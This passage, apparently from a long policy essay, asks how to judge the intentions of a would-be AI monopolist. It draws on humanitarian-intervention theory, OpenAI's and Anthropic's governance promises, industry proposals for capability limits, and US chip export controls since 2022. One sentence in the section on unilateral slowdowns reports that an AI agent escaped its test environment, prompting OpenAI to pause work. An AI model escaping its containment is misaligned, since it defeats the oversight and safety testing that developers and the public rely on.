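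Nardin's worry about a single dominant power applies directly to an AI monopoly. His point about intention is less of a problem for an intervener that strikes a system about to cause a catastrophe, since it has a specific danger to stop. The problem becomes serious if the intervener goes on to halt every programme run by a government it distrusts, because it would then be acting against a type of government rather than a particular threat.

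### Whether the separation lets too much through

Tesón's use of the distinction looks too generous in light of the note by Mill that he quotes. Mill discusses a man who saves someone from drowning in order to torture him to death. Mill says this man differs from an ordinary rescuer in his act as well as his motive, because pulling the victim out of the water is the first step of something far more atrocious than letting him drown.

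By that standard, an army that overthrows a dictator in order to seize the oilfields has a bad intention as well as a bad motive, because it also plans the seizure. The drowning debtor is a misleading comparison because her rescuer hopes only for money she already owes him, and collecting it would not wrong her. Kamm's Weden is harder to classify because it wants cheap oil, and the classification depends largely on whether it would buy the oil or take it.

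Mill's version separates some interveners that Tesón's would treat alike. A president who halts a reckless AI programme to win an election has a selfish motive but need not plan any further wrong. A president who halts it to keep the rest of the world dependent has to plan years of refusals and threats, and perhaps more strikes. Those plans are part of the intention, so even someone who thinks motives are irrelevant to permissibility can object to them.

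A government that has no plan yet for its monopoly poses a difficulty for Mill's test. The strike alone gives it the monopoly, and its ministers may have looked forward to this without ever discussing how to keep it. Under Mill's test, nothing is wrong with their intention the morning after the strike, though something might be a month later, when they turn down the first request to start a safe programme.

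### Reading intention from acts

Alex Bellamy's *Motives, outcomes, intent and the legitimacy of humanitarian intervention* (2004) describes a debate between people who think humanitarian motives make an intervention legitimate and people who point to results, as in Cambodia. Bellamy draws on the classic just war tradition to argue that both sides neglect the actor's intentions, which he considers vital. Judging by intention has a practical advantage over judging by results, because a government has an intention before it acts, when others may still be able to stop it.

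Outsiders still need a way to identify a state's intention. Darrell Cole, a scholar of religion and war, argues that this intention is public, not a private mental event known only to the people in charge. He thinks other countries can check a state's stated aims against how it fights and how it treats the defeated. He tests this view on the Allies in the Second World War and on the two American wars against Iraq. Suárez reached a similar position in the early seventeenth century when he replaced right intention with a proper manner of proceeding.

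At the Carnegie Council debate Kenneth Roth, then the head of Human Rights Watch, showed how such a check might work. He wanted the dominant, though not necessarily the only, purpose of a war to be humanitarian, because that purpose affects many daily decisions about who gets hurt. In Iraq, he said, a government mainly concerned with Iraqis would have sent the several hundred thousand troops that General Eric Shinseki thought necessary to prevent chaos, and would have bombed more carefully. The air force made fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders after locating their satellite phones only to within about 100 metres. All fifty missed their targets, and they killed scores of civilians, if not hundreds.

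Roth's evidence is good but not conclusive. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, liked small, high-tech forces and might have sent too few troops on a purely humanitarian mission too, so the shortage could reflect incompetence rather than indifference. The phone strikes are stronger evidence of indifference, because commanders who kept firing after repeated misses can't have given much weight to the people living nearby.

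Cole's approach also has a problem with timing, because the best evidence of what a state wanted is often how it treats the defeated, and that evidence is available only after the war. In Bangladesh the delay did little harm, since other states could have pressured India if it had stayed.

### The safeguards of 2001

In 2001, an international commission set up by Canada published *The Responsibility to Protect*, a report that tried to define when military intervention is acceptable. It followed the dispute among NATO and other governments over Kosovo and the failure to stop the genocide in Rwanda. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention* gives the report's six criteria as right authority, just cause, right intention, last resort, proportional means and reasonable prospects. The just causes are large-scale loss of life and large-scale ethnic cleansing.

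The commission accepted that states would have other motives, but said that the primary purpose must be to halt or avert human suffering. It suggested that this was more likely if several countries acted together, with the support of the people in danger and of opinion in the region. If the intervener had to occupy territory, it should commit from the outset to returning it.

The first safeguard has a medieval precedent. *The Moral Basis of Humanitarian Intervention* (Nardin, 2000) describes Pope Innocent IV's view that Christians could use force to uphold natural law in non-Christian countries. Innocent expected rulers to use this as an excuse for conquest, so he required them to get the pope's permission first.

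Jeangène Vilmer thinks none of the commission's three safeguards works. States may act together because they all expect to profit, and a superpower can pay others to join it. He cites the 47 countries that the United States listed as its partners over Iraq. Victims may welcome a selfish intervener, and in a dictatorship nobody can safely ask them, so the intervener ends up interpreting their wishes. Neighbouring governments also have interests, and may even want the victims gone.

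India's war, Walzer's best example, supports some of this criticism. India acted alone, and on 7 December the UN General Assembly voted by 104 to 11 for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of troops. The war would therefore have failed the first safeguard and done badly on international opinion. It would have passed on the support of the victims, whose wishes were unusually clear because they had just voted in an election. Walzer also doubts that coalitions are morally better than single states, because he thinks bargaining may cancel some selfish aims but adds others.

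Still, Jeangène Vilmer seems to ask too much of the safeguards. They can't prove that an intention is good, but partners who can refuse to continue make a bad one harder to carry out. Forty-seven countries that need the intervener's AI systems for their hospitals and armies would add very little protection, because they could not easily refuse.

### What would still be visible under an AI monopoly

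Between them, these authors support several signs of a right intention, or of an intervention that deserves approval whatever the intention was:

- The intervener does not obstruct what the people it rescues were trying to achieve (Walzer).
- It takes care not to harm them while it fights (Roth and Cole).
- It stops when it has removed the danger and takes no property. Vitoria, as Nardin reports, demanded both of Spaniards who claimed to be protecting innocent people in America.
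- It leaves, or shares control over what happens next (Walzer).
- It acts with others and has the support of the people in danger (the 2001 commission).
- The people it set out to save are better off as a result (Wheeler and Jeangène Vilmer).

Suppose the intervener has wrecked its rival's data centres, gained a monopoly and become too strong for anyone to remove. Observers could see how carefully it fought but would learn little from this, because the strike took one night and killed few people. The support of those it saved would become less informative with time, since people who depend on a monopolist have good reason to praise it. The results would take time to appear, and by then the intervener's own AI systems might produce much of the information about them.

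Withdrawal is the sign of intention that changes most in the AI case. Anyone could watch Indian soldiers leave Bangladesh. An intervener could maintain an AI monopoly without soldiers abroad, so it could truthfully announce that it had withdrawn everyone while keeping complete control. It could also impose political controls privately by telling a government that its access to the best models depended on how it voted.

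Taking property would be easier to see. A protector might have to destroy the rival's chips or lock them up under inspection, but it would not need to move them into its own data centres or hire the rival's best engineers for its own programme. If it did either, we could reasonably suspect it wanted more than safety. This evidence would also come early, probably within weeks.

The most useful sign would be how the intervener responds to a request to build advanced AI safely. Suppose inspectors whom the intervener did not choose approve the request. A protector might allow the programme with probability 0.7, since it could honestly doubt the inspectors. A dominator that nobody can punish might allow it with probability 0.05. An observer who began with even odds should then be 93% confident that the intervener is a protector if it agrees, and 24% confident if it refuses. India's withdrawal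 was much weaker evidence because India had its own reasons to leave. Restraint by an intervener too strong for anyone to remove would be stronger evidence, since it would have little reason to pretend.

By then, though, a bad answer would come too late to be useful. It would be better to ask sooner, while other states can still threaten sanctions or refuse to supply parts for the intervener's chips. A dominator would have more reason to pretend at that stage, so its agreement would be weaker evidence. But if it refused even a small, closely inspected programme in the first few months, other states would still have time to act.

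## OpenAI: a company founded to prevent an AI monopoly

An organization can also promise to share control before it has any. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose founders feared that one company would end up controlling advanced AI. In its early years it made several promises about what it would do if it came close to that position. Those promises had begun to matter by late 2026, because OpenAI was leading the field together with Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI employees started in 2021.

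The founders were mainly afraid of Google, which had bought the British AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran a fund for start-ups, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Early in 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, and described its philosophy as "one mind to rule the world".

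If OpenAI got there first, it might have a monopoly itself. The founders' public answer was openness. They wanted AI to be "broadly and evenly distributed", encouraged their researchers to publish, and offered to share any patents. But three weeks after the launch Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, wrote to the other founders that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". There are honest reasons not to publish a dangerous design, and Sutskever still wanted everyone to benefit from the results. Even so, the founders privately expected to give up openness, the one safeguard that would have made it hard for OpenAI to keep a lead.

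### What the founders accused each other of

By 2017 the founders thought they needed billions of dollars for computers, more than donors would give, and they discussed setting up a company. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares, control the board at the start, and be chief executive. On 20 September Sutskever, writing also for Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk that these terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Musk had said he did not want such control, but Sutskever thought the negotiations had shown how much it mattered to him.

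In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, since his stated reasons kept changing, and asked how this was connected to his political goals. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit. Altman said he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Musk left the board in February 2018.

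The litigation between Musk and OpenAI later made these emails public. They are better evidence than the founding announcement because the founders were trying to persuade each other rather than the public. Still, the emails mainly show what the founders suspected. Musk had written that he would have control only at first and that this would change quickly as the board grew, which may have been true.

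Sutskever's best argument does not depend on what Musk wanted. He wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship, so it would be a bad idea to adopt a structure that let Musk become a dictator if he chose to, when other structures were available. Even someone who fully trusted Musk could accept this argument, since Musk might change his mind or sell his shares.

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and OpenAI had abandoned the nonprofit mission for commercial gain, particularly through the Microsoft partnership. He lost in May 2026. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reports that nine jurors in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had filed too late, and the judge then dismissed the $150 billion case. Because the jury ruled on the filing deadline, it did not decide whether anyone had broken a promise. OpenAI had also argued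 that Musk supported commercial structures while he was there, and the emails support this.

Brockman's private notes from late 2017, which emerged in the case, are unusually direct evidence of his intentions. He worried that telling Musk they were committed to the nonprofit would turn out to be a lie if they converted it into a company three months later. OpenAI says Musk's lawyers quoted the notes selectively. On the least damaging reading, Brockman was undecided and knew that a firm promise would misrepresent this. An outsider who heard only the promise could not have known how undecided he was.

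### Nonprofit control and the cap on profits

In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company, and the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit.

The board tried to use its control in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit, many of them to join Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors were leaving. The board had the legal power to remove him, but the staff were free to quit, and it could not run a laboratory without researchers. People who rely on a commitment like this need to know whether the body with the power to enforce it could use that power and remain in place.

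In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. The restructuring of October 2025 removed the cap on investors' returns and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the directors and received about 26% of the shares.

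To illustrate the change with invented numbers, suppose the caps had limited investors and staff to a total of $300 billion, and that they were paid before the nonprofit.

| Total the company pays out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | nothing | $52 billion |
| $405 billion | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

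The table ignores the extra shares the Foundation can get if the company's value rises more than tenfold. The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does fairly well. It is much worse if OpenAI comes to dominate the world economy, which is the situation the founders had feared and the one in which the cap mattered most.

Altman said in May 2025 that the cap made sense when it looked as if there might be one dominant AGI effort, but not in a world with many great AGI companies. This isn't very convincing. If many companies succeed, none of them is likely to earn its early investors 100 times their investment, so keeping a cap that high would cost those investors little. Altman could reply that later investors had lower caps, which a very successful company might reach without dominating, and that they wouldn't provide enough money on those terms. That is a reason to raise the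 later caps, but it doesn't explain why there should be no limit.

### The promise to stop competing

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

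This is a remarkable promise for a company to make, and keeping it could have been very expensive. By September 2026, it looked plausible that the condition about timing had been met. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI's leaders were talking about the arrival of AGI. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race. Yet OpenAI kept competing with Anthropic.

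That is not clearly a breach. OpenAI could say that it was ahead, or that Anthropic was not careful enough to qualify. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that month that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. If they are right, no project deserved OpenAI's help. But OpenAI itself decides whether its rivals are value-aligned and how close they are, much as the US government decided when Cuba was pacified. A company that never meant to stop could give the same reasons.

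The clause also fits awkwardly with the founders' fear of a monopoly. If OpenAI kept its word, the leading project would gain a second laboratory's researchers and computers and lose its strongest competitor. This might well be safer than a race, but it would make an AI monopoly more likely, and OpenAI did not ask the other project to promise anything in return.

### Pledging extreme profits in advance

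In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous, for example more than 1% of the world's annual economic output. The share given away would rise with the profits.

Suppose that world output is $120 trillion a year, and that a company pledges 20% of any annual profit between 1% and 10% of that output. If its profit is $200 billion, it owes nothing, because the threshold is $1.2 trillion. If its profit is $3.6 trillion, it owes 20% of the $2.4 trillion above the threshold, which is $480 billion for that year.

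Asking for the pledge early is clever because almost no company expects to earn such sums, so signing today has little expected cost and may bring goodwill from the public and from employees. Once a company has the profits, it has a strong reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American corporate law would let directors make such a pledge, and that a contract would let the recipients enforce it.

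This pledge costs more to a company that privately expects a monopoly than to one that does not, so it reveals slightly more about the company making it than a cheap promise usually does. For a company that puts its chance of earning $3.6 trillion in a given year at 1 in 100,000, the pledge costs $4.8 million a year on average. At a chance of 1 in 20, it costs $24 billion. But a company that expects a monopoly may still have good intentions, so the pledge is better evidence of a company's expectations than of its intentions.

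The clause would also help answer the complaint that an intervener profits from the people it has disarmed. By making the pledge before the strike, the intervener would show that it planned to give some of those profits away, which matters on McMahan's view. The clause's main weakness is that it covers money but not control. A dominator might pay out half its profits while still deciding which countries could use its systems. It could also keep its profits below the threshold by selling cheaply to governments that obeyed it.

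### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

In 2023 Anthropic described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and would gradually gain the power to elect most of its directors. According to Fortune's account of the filing Anthropic made in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, the trust elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company of their own, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Their control ends once the number of them in that company has been below three for 90 days.

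These rules mostly constrain the public shareholders. If investors wanted Anthropic to release a dangerous model to make money, they could not replace the board. The rules put much less constraint on the trustees, who choose most of the directors, or the founders, who can outvote everyone else. The power to choose directors also doesn't determine what those directors would do with an AI monopoly.

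The trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. If that is still the procedure and the founders' share counts in the vote, no amendment could pass without the founders' support. With a 75% threshold, the founders would need only half of the remaining votes to pass one. The trust would then protect much better against investors than against the founders.

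Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge is fair evidence that they are not mainly after wealth, but it is hardly evidence about power, since they can give away the equity without losing the vote. OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage that public officials supervise the charity at the top, and their involvement helped preserve the nonprofit's control in 2025.

A company that doesn't have to listen to shareholders can give up a monopoly more easily, because nobody can sue or vote to stop it. It can also keep one more easily if its founders come to like having it.

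### The proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that all leading labs accept limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal's two principles. The limit on how far AI may exceed people can rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a lab must show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

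OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. They leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In its 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI had already called for people around the world to set the bounds democratically, and admitted that it did not yet know how. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the new proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a principle can come before a specific limit,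 but no lab has to do anything differently until somebody sets one.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, and offered to work on shared measures. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. A limit on loss would also push labs to put more effort into that later stage.

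Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading labs, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

### Whether shared limits protect the leaders

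An agreement among the leading companies to slow down can look much like a cartel. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a September antitrust suit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, which may have harmed paying subscribers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the big companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf complains that Anthropic asked for a slower race while it was winning, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

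David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, objects to the costs of a law proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, not to OpenAI's plan. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* explains that the rules under discussion would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models use. Large companies could afford to comply more easily than small ones. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Sacks calls this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gets the rules that suit it.

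A perplexity cap helps labs that are behind, at least until they reach it too. Suppose one lab is a year ahead of another and reaches the cap today. By Ivanov's estimate, it makes about half a year's normal progress over the next year, while its rival, still below the cap, makes a full year's. The lead shrinks to about half a year. But the leader may have more money for the safeguards that OpenAI wants labs to demonstrate before passing a threshold. If those are expensive, the leader could pass first and its lead would grow again. Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against expensive proof of safety than against the cap itself.

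The companies reply that they can't be careful alone. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious labs would fall behind. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says the company does not want power concentrated among a few companies, governments or individuals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture and says the company has tried to put prudence before profit. He argues that commercial competition makes the risks worse, so everyone must slow down.

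This answer is reasonable, but a company that wanted to protect its lead could give it too. Sacks had suggested a sharper test in September. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the labs to slow down without asking for anything in return. A sincere lab might still refuse, because a less careful rival could overtake it. The American government has a similar worry about China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because the Chinese would not.

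Both companies have nevertheless slowed some of their work unilaterally. In September, after an agent escaped its test environment, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

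These delays are better evidence than the proposals, though mixed motives could also explain them. Better security protects the public from thieves who would misuse a model, but it also protects the company's most valuable property. OpenAI's pause followed an embarrassing accident, so the company may have had little choice. Amodei wants a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days, several times the wait Anthropic has imposed on itself. The difference could reflect the disadvantage of acting alone, or it could show how much delay the company will accept when its competitors don't share it.

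OpenAI also gave away information by publishing its perplexity scores. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanks the company for doing so despite the real disadvantage to itself, and quotes Pachocki's admission that the scores show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Publishing them is a costly signal because OpenAI cannot take the information back, but a small one because knowing a rival's score does not tell a competitor how to match it.

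Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that the companies could form a cartel, because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta does not want to join one and technology executives are too competitive. This is somewhat reassuring to people who fear collusion, but a safety agreement would also need these companies to hold back, so it would probably fail for the same reasons.

### Broken, amended and untriggered promises

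People who distrust OpenAI often say that it has broken its promises, and the clearest case concerns computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything like that share. OpenAI may have meant the promise when it made it, but the breach shows that the company gave this work lower priority once other projects needed the same chips.

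The cap on profits is different, because OpenAI changed it through a legal process and the attorneys general did not block the result. Nobody who invested under the old terms has a complaint. Legality matters for deciding whether the company wronged anyone, but much less for judging its intention. Investors wanted the change, which removed the limit on what they could earn from a monopoly. This suggests that OpenAI cared more about raising money than about keeping that limit, though it may have wanted the money to stay ahead of companies it trusted less.

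The amendment was lawful, but that made little difference to outsiders who were counting on the cap, because they had no vote on it. If the maker of a promise can amend it, the promise protects other people only if someone who shares their interests has to agree to the change.

The charter's promise to stop competing has never taken effect, so OpenAI has neither kept nor broken it. We can learn something from an untriggered promise only if there was an occasion when it should have applied, and the vague conditions make that hard to establish. We could learn more if OpenAI said now what a rival would have to do to qualify and let someone outside the company judge whether a rival had done it. OpenAI would give up nothing by doing this while it was ahead, and others could hold it to those terms if it fell behind.

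## American export controls on AI chips since 2022

A government can hold back a rival's AI without an attack by restricting its supply of chips. The United States has been doing this to China since October 2022. Its export controls have slowed China's AI companies without stopping them. Although the controls are not war, they are the closest real counterpart to the strike on the data centres. Officials have had to publish and revise them for four years, which has left more evidence of intention than one night of sabotage would.

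Chips are a good place to apply pressure because few companies can make them. Training an advanced model takes an enormous number of calculations, and specialised chips perform many of them at once. Making these chips requires some of the world's most sophisticated equipment, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. A rival can copy an algorithm or hire an engineer far more easily than it can reproduce 100,000 chips. Nearly every advanced chip also depends on American designs, software or machines, so the US government claims authority even over chips that foreigners make and sell to each other.

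The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, announced the first rules in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The main ones were these:

- Exporters needed a licence to send China the most powerful computing chips, or computers containing them.
- They also needed a licence for items destined for a Chinese supercomputer.
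- The bureau would normally refuse licences for equipment going to Chinese-owned factories that made advanced chips.
- Americans could not help factories in China make such chips without a licence.
- Some of the restrictions covered foreign-made products too.

### Military security and the largest possible lead

The bureau said China used these chips to build advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. Alan Estevez, the official in charge, said his aim was to keep sensitive technologies with military applications from China's armed forces and intelligence services.

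Three weeks earlier President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (2022), had given a broader reason. He said the United States used to try to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but for advanced chips it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The remark reflected more than his own view, since the bureau cited it when it briefed the public on the new rules, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

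Before 2022, the US government had already blocked exports that were likely to serve military purposes and those that would take away its advantage in commercial technologies with possible military uses, as the Washington think tank CNAS explained in *The Illusion of Controls* (2023). Since 2022, it has sought a lead with no upper limit. CSIS, another Washington think tank, concluded that the new controls were meant to slow China's development dramatically, "if not freeze" it.

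Sullivan said that leadership in computing was itself essential to national security, so wanting the lead does not show that military security was only the official reason for the controls. If he was right, the United States protects itself by leading, much as an intervener who thinks AI is safe only in its own hands protects people by keeping a monopoly. But any state could excuse domination by calling it security, so it would help to know what harm the lead is supposed to prevent. Chinese weapons are a clear example. Sullivan made the same claim about biotechnology and clean energy, however, and it is harder to see what danger a Chinese lead in clean energy would pose beyond the loss of an American one.

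### What China, American supporters and Nvidia say

The day after the bureau announced the rules, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its hegemony in science and technology. China has an obvious interest in making this accusation because it wants the chips. It also puts pressure on others by restricting its own exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and arms manufacturers need. The accusation could still be true, and Sullivan came close to admitting it in his remark.

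American supporters of the controls have interests too. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, proposed extending the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent over the internet, which he called "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). He may well be right about the loophole, but politicians can also win votes by being tough on China. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whose company competes with Chinese labs, argued in a January 2025 essay that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most capable models, at least at first, and that they might make this lead last. He wants democracies to have that advantage, which his own company would share.

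Chipmakers want to sell to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Conceding it would also hurt Nvidia, whose share of that market had fallen from 95% to 50% and which expected one ban to cost it $8 billion in a single quarter (SiliconANGLE, 2025). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies would have to verify who was using its chips and where (*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026). Huang was about to appear before Congress, so Nvidia had good reason to announce this whatever it thought of the controls.

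### How the rules changed

Since everyone who explains the controls has something to gain, the government's own revisions are better evidence:

- In December 2024 and January 2025, Biden's officials tightened the rules. One of these changes, the AI Diffusion Rule of January, would have set up licensing for chips worldwide and controlled some models' weights.
- In April 2025, President Trump's government stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China to stay within the limits. It cited national security. In May it said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
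- In July it agreed to let H20 sales resume. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.
- In September it extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. In November it suspended the extension for a year, according to the Federal Register (2025).
- In December it announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, and that the United States would receive 25% of the proceeds. The formal rule followed in January 2026.
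- In November 2026 it restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries, and required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also formally withdrew most of the Diffusion Rule.

The same week, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China and did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

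### Why Washington sold the chips

If the motive was commercial, we would expect the government to have charged as much as it could and allowed more sales when offered enough money. Some of the record fits this. Trump said he asked Nvidia for 20% and Huang negotiated it down to 15%. He said he wanted the country to be paid "because I'm giving you a release" (OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025)). Ruwitch (2025) reports that Trump also suggested he might allow a weakened version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip for 30% to 50%.

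How the government collected its share of the H200 sales also suggests that it cared about the money. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025) had already described the 15% arrangement as potentially unconstitutional. For the H200, the government used an import duty instead. According to the National Law Review, the 25% duty can apply when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan, before they go on to China.

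But a government that mainly wanted money would have allowed more sales. The US government kept its ban on the most advanced chips and limited how many H200s China could buy. The sums were also small. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, and the government's 25% share of that is $600 million. At that rate, it would collect a few hundredths of 1% of what it spends in a year. The companies had much more to gain, and Huang lobbied for months.

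If the government had revised its view of the danger, it should have explained why these chips had become safer to sell. A revised view wouldn't justify a fee, because a payment to the Treasury doesn't make a dangerous chip harmless. Trump did call the H20 obsolete and said that China already had something like it. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the H200, and his own government had called the H20 a security risk four months earlier.

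Other officials had a different theory, in which the danger is China becoming self-sufficient and selling it chips reduces that danger. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security release that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes the administration's vision as keeping China dependent on American AI technology. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that by January 2026 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, was saying that China was rejecting the H200. In November about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. The plan may have been sincere even if it failed, but keeping a rival dependent is still a way of holding power over it.

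If the controls were a bargaining tactic, they should have tightened and loosened as negotiations went badly or well, with China giving something in return. This prediction does best:

- In spring 2025, Washington restricted software for designing chips in response to China's limits on rare earths, as CSIS's *London Calling* describes.
- On 9 June, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said he expected American export controls to ease as soon as the two sides shook hands on rare earths, according to The Washington Times (2025).
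- Later that month, China's commerce ministry said it would approve exports of rare earths if the Americans lifted some of their own restrictions, as Caixin Global (2025) reports.
- The suspension of the affiliates rule and the decision to allow H200 sales both followed Trump's meeting with President Xi Jinping in October.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent denied that the United States was trading chips for rare earths. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that in June he pointed senators to the ban on Nvidia's H20 chip as evidence. The government reversed the ban a month later. This makes his denial hard to rely on, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump shortly before the reversal and may have persuaded him to lift the ban.

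Bargaining with China doesn't explain everything either. Nvidia, not China, was to pay the 15%. And the government issued the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi, which seems inconsistent with protecting a truce. Saying that he wanted something more to trade would make the theory fit any loosening or tightening of the controls. The scandal over smuggled Nvidia chips, which had led Congress to demand stricter enforcement, is a better explanation for the rule.

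The timing of the changes therefore suggests mainly bargaining, and the fees suggest a commercial motive. A revised view of the danger explains less. There may have been no single motive, because the departments disagreed. Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against a company suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. When the bureau finally published the remote-access rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

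None of this proves that the fear of Chinese weapons was false. American arms makers need rare earths, so a government could give up some security on chips to protect its arms supply. The sales do suggest that officials thought the danger from these particular chips was acceptable in return for something else. They are also evidence against the Chinese account, at least in its simplest form, because a state that wanted the largest possible lead above all else would not have allowed sales of the H200 to China.

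### Scope, symmetry and an end to the controls

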